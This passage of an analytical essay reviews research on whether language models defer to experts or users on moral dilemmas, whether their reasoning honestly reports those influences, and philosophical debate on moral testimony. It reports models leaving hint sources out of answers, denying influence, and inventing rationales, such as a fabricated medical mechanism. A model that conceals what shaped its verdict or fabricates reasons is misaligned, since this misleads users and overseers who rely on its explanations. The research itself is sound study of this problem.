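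*Why Models Know But Don't Say* uses an even looser test, which counts any appearance of "professor", "expert" or "authority". Its 58.8% and 38.7% add up to 97.5%, close to the 97.3% in the table. The 58.8% is similar to the 53.9% only by coincidence, since the first measures whether a word appears in two places and the second measures whether the professor served as a reason. The word test also counts a model that merely restates the question before working on it, and might count an unrelated mention of, say, a legal authority.

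The test can still be loose when a model replaces the word search. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a model as the judge, but the model is instructed to look for any reference to a professor, academic authority or Stanford.

Because of these differences, rates from separate studies can't be compared. Young reports that *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's own figures for DeepSeek-R1 are 74.8% when Sonnet was the judge and 94.8% by the phrase method. The two studies also worded their hints differently and may have used different versions of DeepSeek-R1.

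Young considers both readings of the disputed traces defensible, but the strict reading seems better for judging whether a model admits an expert's influence. In every one of these cases, the model chose a different answer without the professor. When it writes that its own analysis also leads to B, that claim is probably false, even if it names the professor.

Hase and Potts (2026) test a model's reasoning without judging its wording in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They give the reasoning to a second model, which predicts the answer the first model would give without the cue. In the nurse's case, a reader of "having weighed the considerations myself, I agree" would predict that the model favors reporting with or without the professor. The baseline verdict was to keep quiet, so the explanation would mislead the reader.

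Their test also penalizes models for crediting an influence that did not change their answer. The score is the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers that the reader detects and the share of uninfluenced answers that the reader correctly leaves unflagged. If a model credits the professor in half of the cases where she changed its answer and in a tenth of the others, its score is √(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.67. A model that always credited her would score zero. The figures from Young and from Chua and Evans come only from changed answers, so the same model would get a perfect score on them.

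Hase and Potts used the test to train models to report more accurately what influenced their answers. On problems about whether one statement follows from another, the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rose by 35 points, and they report gains on ETHICS questions too. Because the training rewards only accurate reporting, a trained model may defer to professors as much as before. The improvement did not extend to cues against an option, such as a professor rejecting A, even though every question had only two options and rejecting A in effect recommends B.

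### Do models credit experts more than users?

A direct comparison would score a professor's endorsement and a user's "I think" by the same standard. The closest figures for recent models, broken down by type of hint, come from *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026), which tested 11 models available in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a subset of these models, it compared seven types of hint, with about 110 trials of each. All the hints endorsed wrong answers to exam questions, and four of the seven types name a source of the kind discussed here.

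| Hint | Mentioned in the reasoning | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| A textbook gives the answer | 71.8% | 40.9% |
| A domain expert marked the answer | 56.4% | 14.5% |
| 87% of respondents chose the answer | 54.5% | 9.1% |
| "A user who is usually correct" believes the answer | 43.6% | 45.5% |

The models followed the user three times as often as the expert but mentioned the user less. Mehta concludes that users' influence is both strong and systematically hidden. The claim that it is strong is doubtful for users in general, because "usually correct" describes a track record, which may be better evidence than the title of expert. It is also unclear whether the person described as "usually correct" is the one asking the question.

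The second half doesn't follow from the table. The rates of mention cover all trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint. The models followed the user in about 50 trials and mentioned the user in about 48, so anywhere from a few to nearly all of the trials in which they followed the user could contain a mention. They mentioned the expert in about 62 trials, and the gap between 62 and 48 would arise by chance roughly 6% of the time if the trials were independent. Mehta's word search could widen or narrow the gap, since it accepts common phrases such as "note that".

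The clearest sign that models credit experts more than users is in Chua and Evans. When models changed an answer after the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", they almost never attributed the change to the user. The same judge found that the reasoning models credited the professor about half of the time or more. But the user's objection came after the first answer and proposed no alternative. A model can present a revision after an objection as a correction of its own mistake, which is less natural when a professor's view is part of the original question. There is no comparison with a user who simply says "I think the answer is D".

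Even the existing comparisons may not carry over to moral questions. Young suggests that the professor hint divides the judges because its role in the reasoning can range from minor to decisive, whereas models tend either to embrace or to ignore a hint about the grader. An ethicist's view is probably even harder to classify. In chemistry, a model has to make the calculation produce the hinted answer, but it can nearly always find a respectable reason for either side of a moral dilemma, so it can easily name the ethicist and then "agree" with her.

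### Is silence concealment?

Mehta thinks models deliberately omit hints. In the main experiment, which used the usually correct user and a tag that marked an answer as verified, models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials under ordinary conditions. When Mehta then asked them whether they had noticed any hints and whether these had influenced them, 99.4% said they had noticed. But the hint was still in the conversation, and the question prompted the model to look for one. Finding it on a second reading doesn't show that the model had taken it into account on the first and chosen to leave it out. Mehta concedes that the question may have inflated the rate.

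In 382 trials from the same data, a model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Mehta classes 317 of these as denials under questioning and 65 as admissions. Only about 33 replies in the whole experiment denied noticing a hint, so most of the 317 must have denied being influenced by it. Those denials aren't necessarily dishonest, because some models would have picked the same wrong option without the hint. Mehta didn't compare each answer with the same model's answer to the question without the hint, so we can't tell which denials were accurate.

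Instructing models to declare any expert's influence might produce false declarations and increase the influence itself. When Mehta told models to look for hints and state whether they would follow them, the models mentioned every hint in the main experiment. In a separate test, however, they also reported hints in 68% of questions that had none. In another, they followed a wrong hint in 53.2% of trials with the instruction, compared with 29.5% without it.

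To conceal an influence, a model must also know about it. In the nurse's case, the baseline verdict comes from a separate conversation, which the model reading the professor's sentence has no record of. To write "I would otherwise have told her to keep quiet", the model would have to predict what it would have said without that sentence. The strict standard in Chua and Evans requires roughly this. A model that fails to meet it may be unable to tell that the professor influenced its verdict.

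Concealment is more plausible when a model states its deference in its reasoning but leaves it out of its answer. Young found this in 38.7% of the professor-influenced responses examined, and the rate was far higher for some models. OLMo-3.1-32B named the professor only in its reasoning in 149 of 153 cases, and gpt-oss-120b in 67 of 71. DeepSeek-R1 was generally more open. In one answer, it said that "the professor's emphasis on (D)" overrides an inconsistency it had found. But it still followed the professor on 328 of the 498 questions.

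Young read more than 60 responses to various hints to see how models left out the hint's source. Most were a single letter with no explanation. Such answers tell us little about moral advice, where people expect reasons. In a few responses, the model referred vaguely to "the given information" instead of the stolen answer key mentioned in the prompt.

In the most troubling type, the model invents a reason for its answer. On a question about urinary catheters in diabetic patients, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included the fact that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported the right option. But its answer defended the hinted option by claiming that diabetics produce more dilute urine and so fewer mineral deposits, a mechanism that appeared nowhere in the reasoning. A reader would assume this was why the model chose that option.

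Young treats some responses as evidence of planned suppression, including one in which gpt-oss-120b writes that it will not state that an option is false, "to avoid confusion". But there the model plans to leave out its own disagreement, not the source of the answer. Young also proposes a less sinister explanation, that training rewards correct final answers but doesn't reward answers for matching the reasoning behind them. Under such training, a model could learn to leave a professor out of its answers without aiming to hide the professor's influence.

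Training on ratings of whole replies may more directly discourage models from acknowledging the cue. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o, standing in for the reward models that developers use, score pairs of replies with the same answer. It preferred the replies that didn't mention the cue. To a rater who doesn't know that the professor's view changed the answer, a reply that argues confidently looks better than one that hesitates and then gives in.

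Style may be another reason that models leave experts out of their moral explanations. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classifies models' moral reasoning by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, in which the highest, "post-conventional" stage appeals to principles that a person has reached independently. The paper finds that models invoke different principles but uniformly write in this style, a pattern it calls moral ventriloquism. If models have learned that a good moral answer appeals to such principles, citing an expert would be out of place even when the expert's view was the reason for the verdict.

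Another, more innocent explanation is that the model found its reasons convincing. A person who hears that an ethicist favors reporting might think again, notice the danger to the sister and change her mind because of it. If she then cited only the danger, her explanation would be sincere, although it would leave out the ethicist's opinion that made her think again. A model's written reasons seem able to affect its choice. In *MoReBench* (2025), human experts wrote arguments for both possible actions in 30 moral cases, and models chose an action after receiving one of these arguments in place of their own reasoning. *MoReBench* concludes that the content of the reasoning can materially influence the choice. But a model that responds to somebody else's argument may still write its own to fit a verdict it has already adopted.

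The two possibilities predict different results in an experiment that none of these studies includes. The model would get the bare question in a new conversation, along with the reasons it gave after the professor's endorsement, with every mention of her removed. If those reasons flip the verdict about as often as the endorsement did, they were probably sufficient to persuade the model. If the model keeps its baseline verdict, the professor's standing was the main cause of the change, and the model produced the reasons afterwards. Because naming a verdict can itself make a model more likely to give it, the control would use reasons that the model writes on request for the same verdict, without having heard of a professor.

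## Do reasoning or instructions to judge independently reduce the effect?

A model that writes out its reasoning about the nurse's case might be swayed less by the professor's view, because it has its own considerations to weigh against it. But it might also use that reasoning to build an argument for the professor's conclusion. Researchers have tested both reasoning and instructions to judge independently, but almost never while comparing expert and user opinions on the same moral questions.

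### Brief reasoning under expert and majority notes

Kim and Flanigan repeated their experiment with a prompt that asked for one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer. Harmful compliance, the share of label-matching verdicts that flip after a misleading note, rose from 37.1% to 50.7% on moral questions, and beneficial compliance rose from 36.8% to 51.0%. In a third version, they replaced the request for reasoning with an instruction to judge independently. The table shows harmful compliance on moral questions for the strongest notes, with expert and majority notes combined.

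| Model | Answer only | Brief reasoning | Independence instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 34.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.2% | 48.5% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10.4% | 31.3% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2% | 57.1% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.9% | 74.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.5% | 90.7% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-24B | 45.6% | 33.4% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.0% | 51.5% | 29.1% |
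| Qwen3-14B | 43.4% | 35.5% | 28.5% |

Reasoning affected the models very differently. GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-24B and Qwen3-14B complied less often when they reasoned, although Mistral's change was not statistically significant. Much of the average rise in compliance comes from Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model. Without it, the average rises 5 points, from 40.4% to 45.7%, instead of 14.

Kim and Flanigan report that reasoning raised harmful compliance in seven of the nine models, with a p-value of 0.02, but their table shows a rise in only six. The published rates reproduce their test statistic if GPT-4o-mini's fall of about 20 points counts as a rise. With the correct sign, the same one-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.10.

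The results for GPT-4o, which cover only expert notes, are more worrying. It abandoned about 10% of its label-matching verdicts when it answered directly and 32% after brief reasoning, even though the brief-reasoning prompt included an instruction to ignore "social noise". On a subset of trials with no limit on reasoning length, it abandoned 56%.

These figures lack a control that would show how many flips the notes caused. All 36 conditions that Kim and Flanigan ran on each question include a note, and the baseline accuracies they report come from the answer-only prompt. If they also used those baselines for the reasoning runs, reasoning alone would have changed some of the verdicts counted as flips. The averages with reasoning, 50.7% and 51.0%, are also close to the 50% expected on a two-option question if the answers had nothing to do with the note or the baseline verdict.

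The notes probably had some effect. When models reasoned, they complied more often with more strongly worded notes, at least when moral and factual questions are pooled. Llama-3.2-1B followed misleading notes 91% of the time, which random answers can't explain. But it is unclear how much reasoning increased compliance, particularly for models whose compliance rates are near 50%.

None of the nine was a frontier model of 2026. The newest, the two Qwen3 models, came out in 2025.

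### What reasoning did in more recent models

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort and colleagues compared models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, with built-in reasoning off and at low effort. They found a more favorable effect of reasoning for some cues. Llama 3.3 70B has no such setting, so they asked it to think step by step.

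In a triage task, models chose which of two groups of people to save from death. Some prompts included the user's opinion, "I personally would prefer to save" one of the groups. Reasoning reduced the effect of social-pressure cues, which include user preferences, emotional appeals and role-play, by 65% on average. But it more than tripled the effect of biased examples, in which the model first saw three similar choices that all favored one group even though it was smaller.

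They also used BBQ, a stereotype test in which a model must say which of two people fits a description although the text supports neither answer. Reasoning reduced the effect of social-pressure cues by only 5% to 26%, and again more than tripled the effect of biased examples. Averaged over all cues, reasoning made three of four models more sensitive. DeepSeek V3.2's average shift rose from 1.00 to 1.84 in log-odds, so a typical cue multiplied or divided the odds of an answer by about 6.3 instead of 2.7. Llama 3.3 70B's average shift fell from 0.89 to 0.71.

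A third set of questions, DailyDilemmas, is the closest to the nurse's case. One question is whether an injured football player should play in a match that his team needs to win. On these questions, the user's preference and emotional appeals were the strongest cues, and reasoning did not clearly reduce the average effect of the cues. The evidence that reasoning reduces the user's influence on a verdict therefore comes mainly from an abstract choice about whom to save.

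The averages also count shifts away from the side a cue favors. On BBQ, 73% of GPT-5.2's significant shifts went against the cue without reasoning, compared with 41% with reasoning. Its average shift grew from 0.48 to 0.64 with reasoning, but the average doesn't indicate whether the model became more deferential.

None of these comparisons includes an expert. Blandfort and colleagues tried one authority cue in a small pilot, in which GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched off, had to choose between patients arriving by private ambulance and patients arriving on foot from a bus terminal. The model favored the patients on foot 47% of the time at baseline, 81% when the chief of emergency medicine preferred them, and 88% when the chief preferred the ambulance patients. It seems to have reacted against an endorsement that favored wealthier patients. The pilot had no matching run with reasoning, so it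 doesn't show whether reasoning would have made the model more or less willing to follow the chief.

Two other papers measure how reasoning affects moral verdicts when the cue is something other than an opinion. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short, irrelevant emotional stories before a moral choice. In scenarios with a clearly preferable action, reasoning reduced the effect of the stories but did not remove it. Qwen3-4B used an irrelevant detail as a premise when it reasoned that a bad experience with an untidy roommate might influence the user's decision. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested how 22 models respond to changes in moral context and found "only marginal differences" when reasoning was enabled.

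### Reasoning models and factual questions

Mammen and colleagues found that models trained to reason were about as susceptible to endorsements as other models on questions in algebra, law and medicine. For example, when a physician endorsed a wrong answer on one set of medical questions, accuracy fell by 27.7 points in a version of OLMo-3.1-32B trained to think before it answers and by 26.3 points in a version without that training. But they read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters, so the thinking version wrote no reasoning before answering. The result shows that training a model to reason does not by itself protect its immediate answers from endorsements, but it provides little evidence about answers that follow written reasoning.

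Joswin and colleagues had models reason in writing after a physician's wrong hint and concluded that reasoning only partly reverses the hint's effect. They give selected examples but no recovery rate, so models may have recovered most of the time or hardly ever.

The examples do show how reasoning can go wrong. In one, a newborn's diapers smell of caramel. Without a hint, Qwen3-8B correctly identified maple syrup urine disease and recommended thiamine. After a physician endorsed the treatment for a different disorder, phenylketonuria, the model changed a medical fact to support that answer, writing that a caramel odor suggests phenylketonuria. In a moral dilemma, a model would rarely have to change a fact, since it could reach the expert's verdict by giving more weight to one respectable consideration than to another.

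Kim and Flanigan found that brief reasoning raised harmful compliance from 31.8% to 47.4% on their own factual questions. The ratio of beneficial to harmful compliance fell from 1.58 to 1.18, so models that reasoned were worse at telling good notes from bad ones. Because the ratio stayed above 1, they interpret the result as a sign that reasoning preserves some ability to filter notes, but the decline is discouraging.

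### Why the results conflict

The most likely explanation is the kind of cue. In the reasoning that Blandfort and colleagues examined, models often dismissed social pressure on principle but treated biased examples as evidence about the task's hidden rule. Kim and Flanigan's expert notes look more like evidence than pressure because they call an option "the only correct answer". A model that thinks longer about such a note may find more reason to believe it.

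The survey cue, which says that other people preferred one option, fits this explanation. Reasoning weakened its effect in the triage task, where the model states a preference, and strengthened it in BBQ, where the question seems to have a correct answer. Kim and Flanigan's notes also present moral questions as if they have correct answers. If this explanation is right, reasoning could make a model follow a user's "I think" statement less and a professor's view more. A study that tested only user opinions would then wrongly suggest that reasoning reduces both effects.

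Model age can't fully explain why the results differ. Brief reasoning tripled harmful compliance in Llama-3.1-70B, while step-by-step reasoning made Llama 3.3 70B, a slightly later model of the same size, less sensitive to cues on BBQ.

The measures differ too. Kim and Flanigan counted changes of answer, while Blandfort and colleagues measured shifts in the odds against a baseline without the cue. A missing baseline for verdicts given with reasoning would inflate the count of changes but not the shift in odds. The amount of reasoning may also matter, since GPT-4o changed its answer more often when it could write more, and Blandfort and colleagues tested only low reasoning effort. Neither team varied the type of cue, the amount of reasoning and the baseline together, so these explanations remain guesses.

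### An instruction to judge independently

In their independence instruction, Kim and Flanigan called the model "an autonomous evaluator" and told it, "Do not conform to external consensus unless it is supported by the provided evidence." On moral questions, harmful compliance fell from 37.1% to 16.3%. It fell in all nine models, though the drop was large in some and modest in others. Llama-3.1-70B almost stopped following misleading notes, while Qwen3-32B still followed 29% of them.

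Beneficial compliance fell almost as much, from 36.8% to 17.2%. Suppose the average model answers the 2,000 moral questions, half with a helpful note and half with a misleading one, and starts with about 1,006 verdicts that match the benchmark's labels. Without the instruction, it loses about 187 of these matches and gains about 183 new ones. With the instruction, it loses about 82 and gains about 85. The instruction more than halves the number of changed verdicts, but about 50% of the final verdicts match the labels either way.

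That standard is weak because the baseline verdicts matched the labels no more often than chance. The experiment found no sign that the instruction improved moral judgment, but it therefore can't rule out an improvement.

The design also made it hard to detect better judgment. A bare endorsement contains no evidence, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly would ignore every note, including those that favored the labeled answer. Telling independent judgment from stubbornness requires notes that give reasons, some real and some fake.

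On factual questions, the ratio of beneficial to harmful compliance rose from 1.59 to 1.95 with the instruction. Kim and Flanigan suggest that such instructions can make a model better at filtering notes when the question has a stable answer, but the ratio can rise without any such improvement. For example, if beneficial compliance fell from 40% to 20% and harmful compliance from 32% to 12%, the ratio would rise from 1.25 to 1.67 while the gap stayed at 8 points. The ratio on moral questions also rose, from 1.04 to 1.18, mostly because Llama-3.2-1B followed 1.1% of helpful notes and 0.4% of misleading ones. Without that model, the average ratio is about 0.98.

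Whether less movement is an improvement depends on how often the experts are right. Based on Kim and Flanigan's average rates on factual questions without the instruction, a misleading note reduces the average model's correct answers by about 22 per 100 questions, and a helpful note increases them by about 12. The notes therefore raise accuracy only if more than about 64% of them are right. Real experts in their own field should easily meet that threshold, so a model told to discount them would lose useful corrections. The same reasoning does not extend to an invented professor in a user's prompt.

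Instructions can also fail. Shaw and colleagues told models to ignore morally irrelevant context, but this did not consistently reduce the effect of the emotional stories, and it increased the effect in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. With Kim and Flanigan's instruction, however, Llama-3.2-3B followed misleading notes about half as often. That instruction named the kind of influence to resist, and the notes had an easily recognized, labeled format, whereas Shaw and colleagues left the model to work out which details were irrelevant. A user's passing mention that her ethics professor would report the colleague falls somewhere between these cases in how easy it is to recognize.

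The instruction may not help much against the user's own opinion either. It warns against "external consensus", and a model may not regard the person it is talking to as external. Kim and Flanigan didn't test the influence of the user's own opinion, so their experiment doesn't show whether one instruction would work against both expert endorsements and user opinions.

### Training models to update selectively

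Training could in principle teach a model when an endorsement should change its verdict. Kim and Flanigan suggest, but do not test, training on contrasting moral scenarios in which the model should accept a social cue in one and reject the same cue in the other, depending on the content. In the nurse's case, the professor's title would appear in both versions. In the first, the professor would point out that the drug is dangerous once it expires, and in the second she would say only that many people feel strongly about such cases. A model could not pass both versions by always following her title or always ignoring her.

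Existing training against sycophancy does not necessarily teach a model when to defer to a user. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on synthetic examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on whether a claim was true, and the models then agreed with users less often on new questions. This training helps when the user is guessing, but it gives the model no practice in accepting a user's correction. Joswin and colleagues also cite Beigi and colleagues, who use reinforcement learning to train models to account for their own uncertainty when they reason. A model that can detect its own uncertainty has some basis for deciding when to defer. This would matter most in moral dilemmas, where models are often unsure, but it would not show whether the expert's view is better than the model's.

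Hase and Potts did test their training on ETHICS questions, but it targets how accurately a model reports an influence, not the influence itself.

Lowering agreement with users doesn't seem to automatically lower deference to experts. In Kumar and Chopra's trivia experiments, some models that resisted a user still followed a source, and a standard method for reducing sycophancy lowered deference to the source more than agreement with the user. Neither finding involves moral verdicts, but both are reasons to test deference to experts separately after any training that targets agreement with users.

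Contrasting scenarios are hard to use on moral questions because somebody has to decide in advance which endorsements should change the verdict. Sham reasons are easy to label, but it is hard to label a professor's endorsement that comes without reasons. One way around this would be to train on factual questions, making some sources right 90% of the time and others 55%, and reward the model for accurate answers. The model might learn to weigh sources by their reliability and do the same on moral questions. But it might just as easily learn that titles predict correct answers, and then trust an ethicist's title more than before.

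## How much weight should an ethicist's view carry?

We need an estimate of how often ethicists are right about cases like the nurse's before we can tell from flip rates whether a model gives an ethicist's view too much weight. We also need an answer to the older objection that adults shouldn't get their moral views from other people at all.

### The case for moral experts

For part of the twentieth century, leading philosophers denied that their training made them better judges of right and wrong. A. J. Ayer thought that moral judgments express attitudes and can't be true or false, so people who looked to moral philosophers for guidance were making a mistake. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have "no special information not available to the general public" about the subject. Singer (1972), in *Moral Experts*, disagreed, and his argument has four steps:

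1. Being good takes more than caring about what is right, because values conflict. If a wealthy man overpays me, honesty favors telling him and charity favors giving the money to famine relief.
2. A person could settle such conflicts by following her society's moral code only if the code were perfect and undisputed.
3. Otherwise she has to think the question out. That means gathering facts, choosing the relevant ones, combining them with her moral views and guarding against her own bias.
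4. All of this is difficult. Someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time, can be expected to reach a soundly based conclusion more often than someone who doesn't.

In the first step, Singer replies to Gilbert Ryle, who held that knowing right from wrong involves caring about it and so isn't really knowledge. Ryle thought an honest man is not an expert at anything. Singer responds that honesty alone is comparatively simple, and that many well-meaning people in history were badly misguided.

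Singer's conclusion is a claim about frequency, the kind of claim needed to estimate an ethicist's reliability. But he supports it by analyzing the task, not by counting anyone's correct verdicts. The nurse's case also shows that different people may have different advantages. The professor has the concepts, the time and no friendship with the colleague, while the nurse knows whether the hospital was about to throw the medicine away and what happened the last time somebody reported a colleague.

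Singer (2015) returned to the argument decades later in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*. He notes that Broad's remark comes from an essay on Britain's wartime tribunals for conscientious objectors. Broad concluded that the tribunals had an almost impossible task, so he came close to telling the government what to do while denying that this was his job. He also described a moral philosopher's job as analyzing moral concepts, clearing up confusions and seeing whether moral beliefs form a coherent system. Singer thinks that much of practical ethics rests on this work.

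Singer acknowledges that coherence has limits as a guide. Most people believe it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet they don't condemn a failure to save a distant child at a similar cost. They could resolve this conflict by starting to give to distant children, or by deciding that leaving the child in the pond is not wrong.

If training mainly improves a person's ability to find contradictions and muddled concepts, most of an ethicist's advantage is in her arguments, which a bare endorsement leaves out. A professor might point out to the nurse that she would have reported a colleague she disliked. To be consistent, the nurse could report both colleagues or neither, and she wouldn't learn from the sentence "A professor of medical ethics says she should report him" why the professor preferred reporting both.

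Broad's modesty also persists. Mintz-Woo's *How moral philosophers can help society* (2025) sorts views on how philosophers should affect the public's moral beliefs into three families, one of which is that there should be basically no relationship between the two.

### Is it wrong to take a moral verdict on trust?

Alison Hills accepts that people may be able to gain moral knowledge from others but doubts that they should usually settle for it. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses "pure" moral testimony, which is a bare endorsement under another name. Nobody objects to trusting a friend about whether animals can suffer. Trusting her that eating them is wrong, and acting on it, seems odd to many philosophers. Hills explains the oddity as follows:

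1. An action has moral worth if the person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Kant's shopkeeper who gives correct change out of self-interest does the right thing, but his action has no moral worth.
2. To act for those reasons, the person has to understand why the action is right.
3. Understanding is a set of abilities. They include following an explanation, giving one in her own words and reaching the right conclusion in a similar but not identical case.
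4. People develop abilities through practice, and hearing a verdict doesn't usually supply them.
5. Someone who acts on a bare verdict may therefore do the right thing, but without moral worth.

Hills allows that some people with poor moral judgment would do better to find a reliable adviser and do as she says. Similarly, a temperate person would have one glass of wine, but somebody who can't stop at one shouldn't imitate her.

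The best reply comes from Paulina Sliwa, who argues in *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) that someone who doubts her own judgment and asks a better judge is already doing something morally worthy, because she wants to get the answer right. Refusing good advice in order to keep full credit for the action would be worse. Testimony can also include an explanation, as when a friend says that a plan is wrong because it is cruel. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) argues more narrowly, against Hills, that a way of forming beliefs can fall short of the ideal without being bad, and that ignoring reliable testimony need not give anyone more understanding.

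For a chat assistant, this dispute is more about the person asking than about the model. If the nurse reads the professor's reason, she can test it and apply it to other cases, which she can't do with only "You should report him". So even a model that is right to move toward the professor's view has a reason to pass on her argument when the model has it.

Sarah McGrath raises a different doubt, about how to identify a moral expert. We can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but McGrath argues, in a passage that Sliwa quotes, that we have no independent access to the answers to moral questions. To check a moral adviser, we would have to work through the questions ourselves. Clear evidence that somebody has unusually good moral judgment is therefore hard to get.

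Sliwa gives three replies. First, patients don't choose doctors by grading their answers to controversial medical questions, and couldn't if they tried. Second, the same check is missing for a person's own judgment, so its absence gives her no reason to prefer herself to the adviser. Third, she needs to know only that the adviser is reliable on this question, and it may be enough to have seen the adviser judge well before or to have a recommendation from somebody trustworthy.

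I find these replies convincing when the adviser is a friend, but much less so when the model has only a title in a prompt. All of Sliwa's grounds for trust involve knowing something about the particular adviser. A model that reads "a professor of medical ethics" has no track record or recommendation to go on, so it can only estimate how reliable people with that title tend to be.

McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, also sees a puzzle for moral realists, who think there are moral facts to discover. McGrath observes that if such facts exist, some people should be better at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* proposes that the suspicion of moral deference is actually about deferring to a peer, meaning someone no better placed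 than oneself to know the answer.

### When deference goes wrong, and who counts as an expert

Sliwa thinks the disturbing examples of moral deference are disturbing for reasons other than the deference. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save a drowning child is disturbing because he doesn't already know that he should. A woman who leaves every moral decision to her husband has given up on making decisions, and it would be just as troubling if she let him choose her clothes.

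Of the explanations for unease about moral deference, controversy matters most for models. Eleanor asks a friend whether eating meat is wrong and believes the answer. According to Sliwa, this is troubling because thoughtful people disagree about meat, so an equally sensible friend might have told her the opposite. Sliwa compares this to a Monet whose authenticity experts dispute. The owner can't settle the matter by picking one expert, even though art experts are usually worth trusting. Hills accepts that controversy explains part of the unease but considers it disputed whether Sliwa's explanations cover all of it. People who decline to defer often think they should work the question out for themselves. Doubts about reliability don't explain this, since those doubts apply to their own judgment too.

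The nurse's case is closer to the meat question than to the drowning child, and so are most of the dilemmas that researchers choose because reasonable people disagree about them. By Sliwa's argument, a single bare endorsement should have little effect on the answers to these questions, whatever the endorser's title.

Hills's positive examples also separate expertise from credentials. She compares applying a moral concept to reading an X-ray, where experience teaches people to notice what others miss. A student from a minority group may be quicker to see that a joke is racist, although background doesn't guarantee this. She describes a similar case from Karen Jones, in which Peter opposes sexism but often fails to recognize it. Jones thinks he should accept the judgment of the women who tell him somebody is sexist, even when he can't see their reasons.

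None of these experts has a degree in ethics, and in a conversation with a chatbot the experienced person may well be the user. A nurse with twenty years on the ward who writes "I think she should report him" could be a better source on this question than a professor who has never worked in a hospital. An experiment that counts every move toward the expert as reasonable and every move toward the user as sycophancy could therefore misclassify some of them.

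### The same question in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how far a view should move a verdict, given how reliable its source is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model starts out 50% confident that the nurse should report, and that the professor gives the correct verdict in such cases 70% of the time, whichever verdict that is. Her endorsement of reporting is then 7/3 times as likely if reporting is right as if it is wrong. The odds go from 1:1 to 7:3, so the model should become 70% confident that the nurse should report. The same endorsement from a user who is right 60% of the time should, on its own, move the model to 60%. If the professor favors reporting and the user favors keeping quiet, the odds are 7/3 × 2/3, or 14:9, which makes reporting 61% likely to be right.

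The effect of an endorsement should also depend on how confident the model already is. A model that is 80% confident in keeping quiet gives reporting odds of 1:4. The professor's endorsement raises them to 7:12, or 37%, so the model should become less sure but keep its verdict. An endorsement should flip a yes/no verdict only if the model's confidence in that verdict is lower than the source's reliability. The strongest expert notes in Kim and Flanigan's experiment flipped about 39% of the moral verdicts they opposed. That was reasonable only if the models' confidence was lower than the authorities' reliability for roughly that share of verdicts. A model whose confidence in keeping quiet falls from 90% to 60% after one sentence has treated the professor as right about 86% of the time.

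These calculations assume that the user would have mentioned the professor's view whichever side the professor took. But a user who wants the colleague reported may ask several ethicists and mention only one who agrees. If she asks up to five, each right 70% of the time, she will find a supporter 99.8% of the time when reporting is right and 83% of the time when it is wrong. The endorsement is then only 1.2 times as likely when reporting is right as when it is wrong. If she could always have found a supporter, the endorsement is equally likely in both cases and provides no evidence. The model can't tell whether the user selected the endorsement this way.

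The weight of a panel's verdict depends on how independently its members reached it. Three professors who reach the same verdict separately provide much stronger evidence than one, but three who learned it from the same teacher may provide no more than the teacher would. The last column below shows how much confidence in reporting each endorsement warrants, starting from even odds and assuming every ethicist is right 70% of the time.

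| Who favors reporting | How many times as likely if reporting is right | Warranted confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One professor, cited whichever side she took | 2.3 | 70% |
| A supporter found among two professors | 1.8 | 64% |
| A supporter found among five professors | 1.2 | 55% |
| A supporter whom the user could always have found | 1 | 50% |
| Three professors who judged independently | 12.7 | 93% |
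| Three professors, with an even chance that all repeat one shared view | 3.2 | 76% |
| Nine professors who judged independently | about 2,050 | over 99.9% |
| Nine professors, with an even chance that all repeat one shared view | 2.5 | 71% |

If the professors may share a source, agreement among nine of them is weaker evidence than agreement among three. Nine independent people who are each right 70% of the time would all be right only 4% of the time, so unanimity among nine is mostly evidence that they are repeating the same view. Bajaj and Tiganj's models gave group size little weight compared with the respondents' label, which may be more sensible than it looks.

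The weight of an ethicist's view should depend on how reliable she is on the question at hand. Suppose that 65% of ethicists favor one side of a dispute and that such majorities are right 80% of the time. An ethicist picked at random is then right 59% of the time (0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35), although she may do much better on easier questions. If the profession divides evenly, she is right half the time and her endorsement provides no evidence. The division of the whole profession would be stronger evidence than her view, since it would justify 80% confidence in the majority's side. If a model already had that information, the view of one randomly chosen ethicist would add nothing.

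### What a professional code adds

A code of conduct doesn't fit this calculation well, because it may be a rule for members rather than a finding about right and wrong. The duty it creates for the nurse holds even if the people who wrote it judge individual cases badly, and it doesn't apply to the colleague's sister or to a friend who saw him take the medicine.

A good rule can also give the wrong answer in a particular case. The association might require reporting without exception because nurses who could choose would protect their friends. Suppose the rule gives the right answer in 90% of cases, and most cases involve usable drugs that somebody meant to sell. We can infer little from that rate about a case involving expired medicine for an uninsured relative. The association's position is then strong evidence about what the profession demands of the nurse, but weak evidence about whether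 the demand is right in this case.

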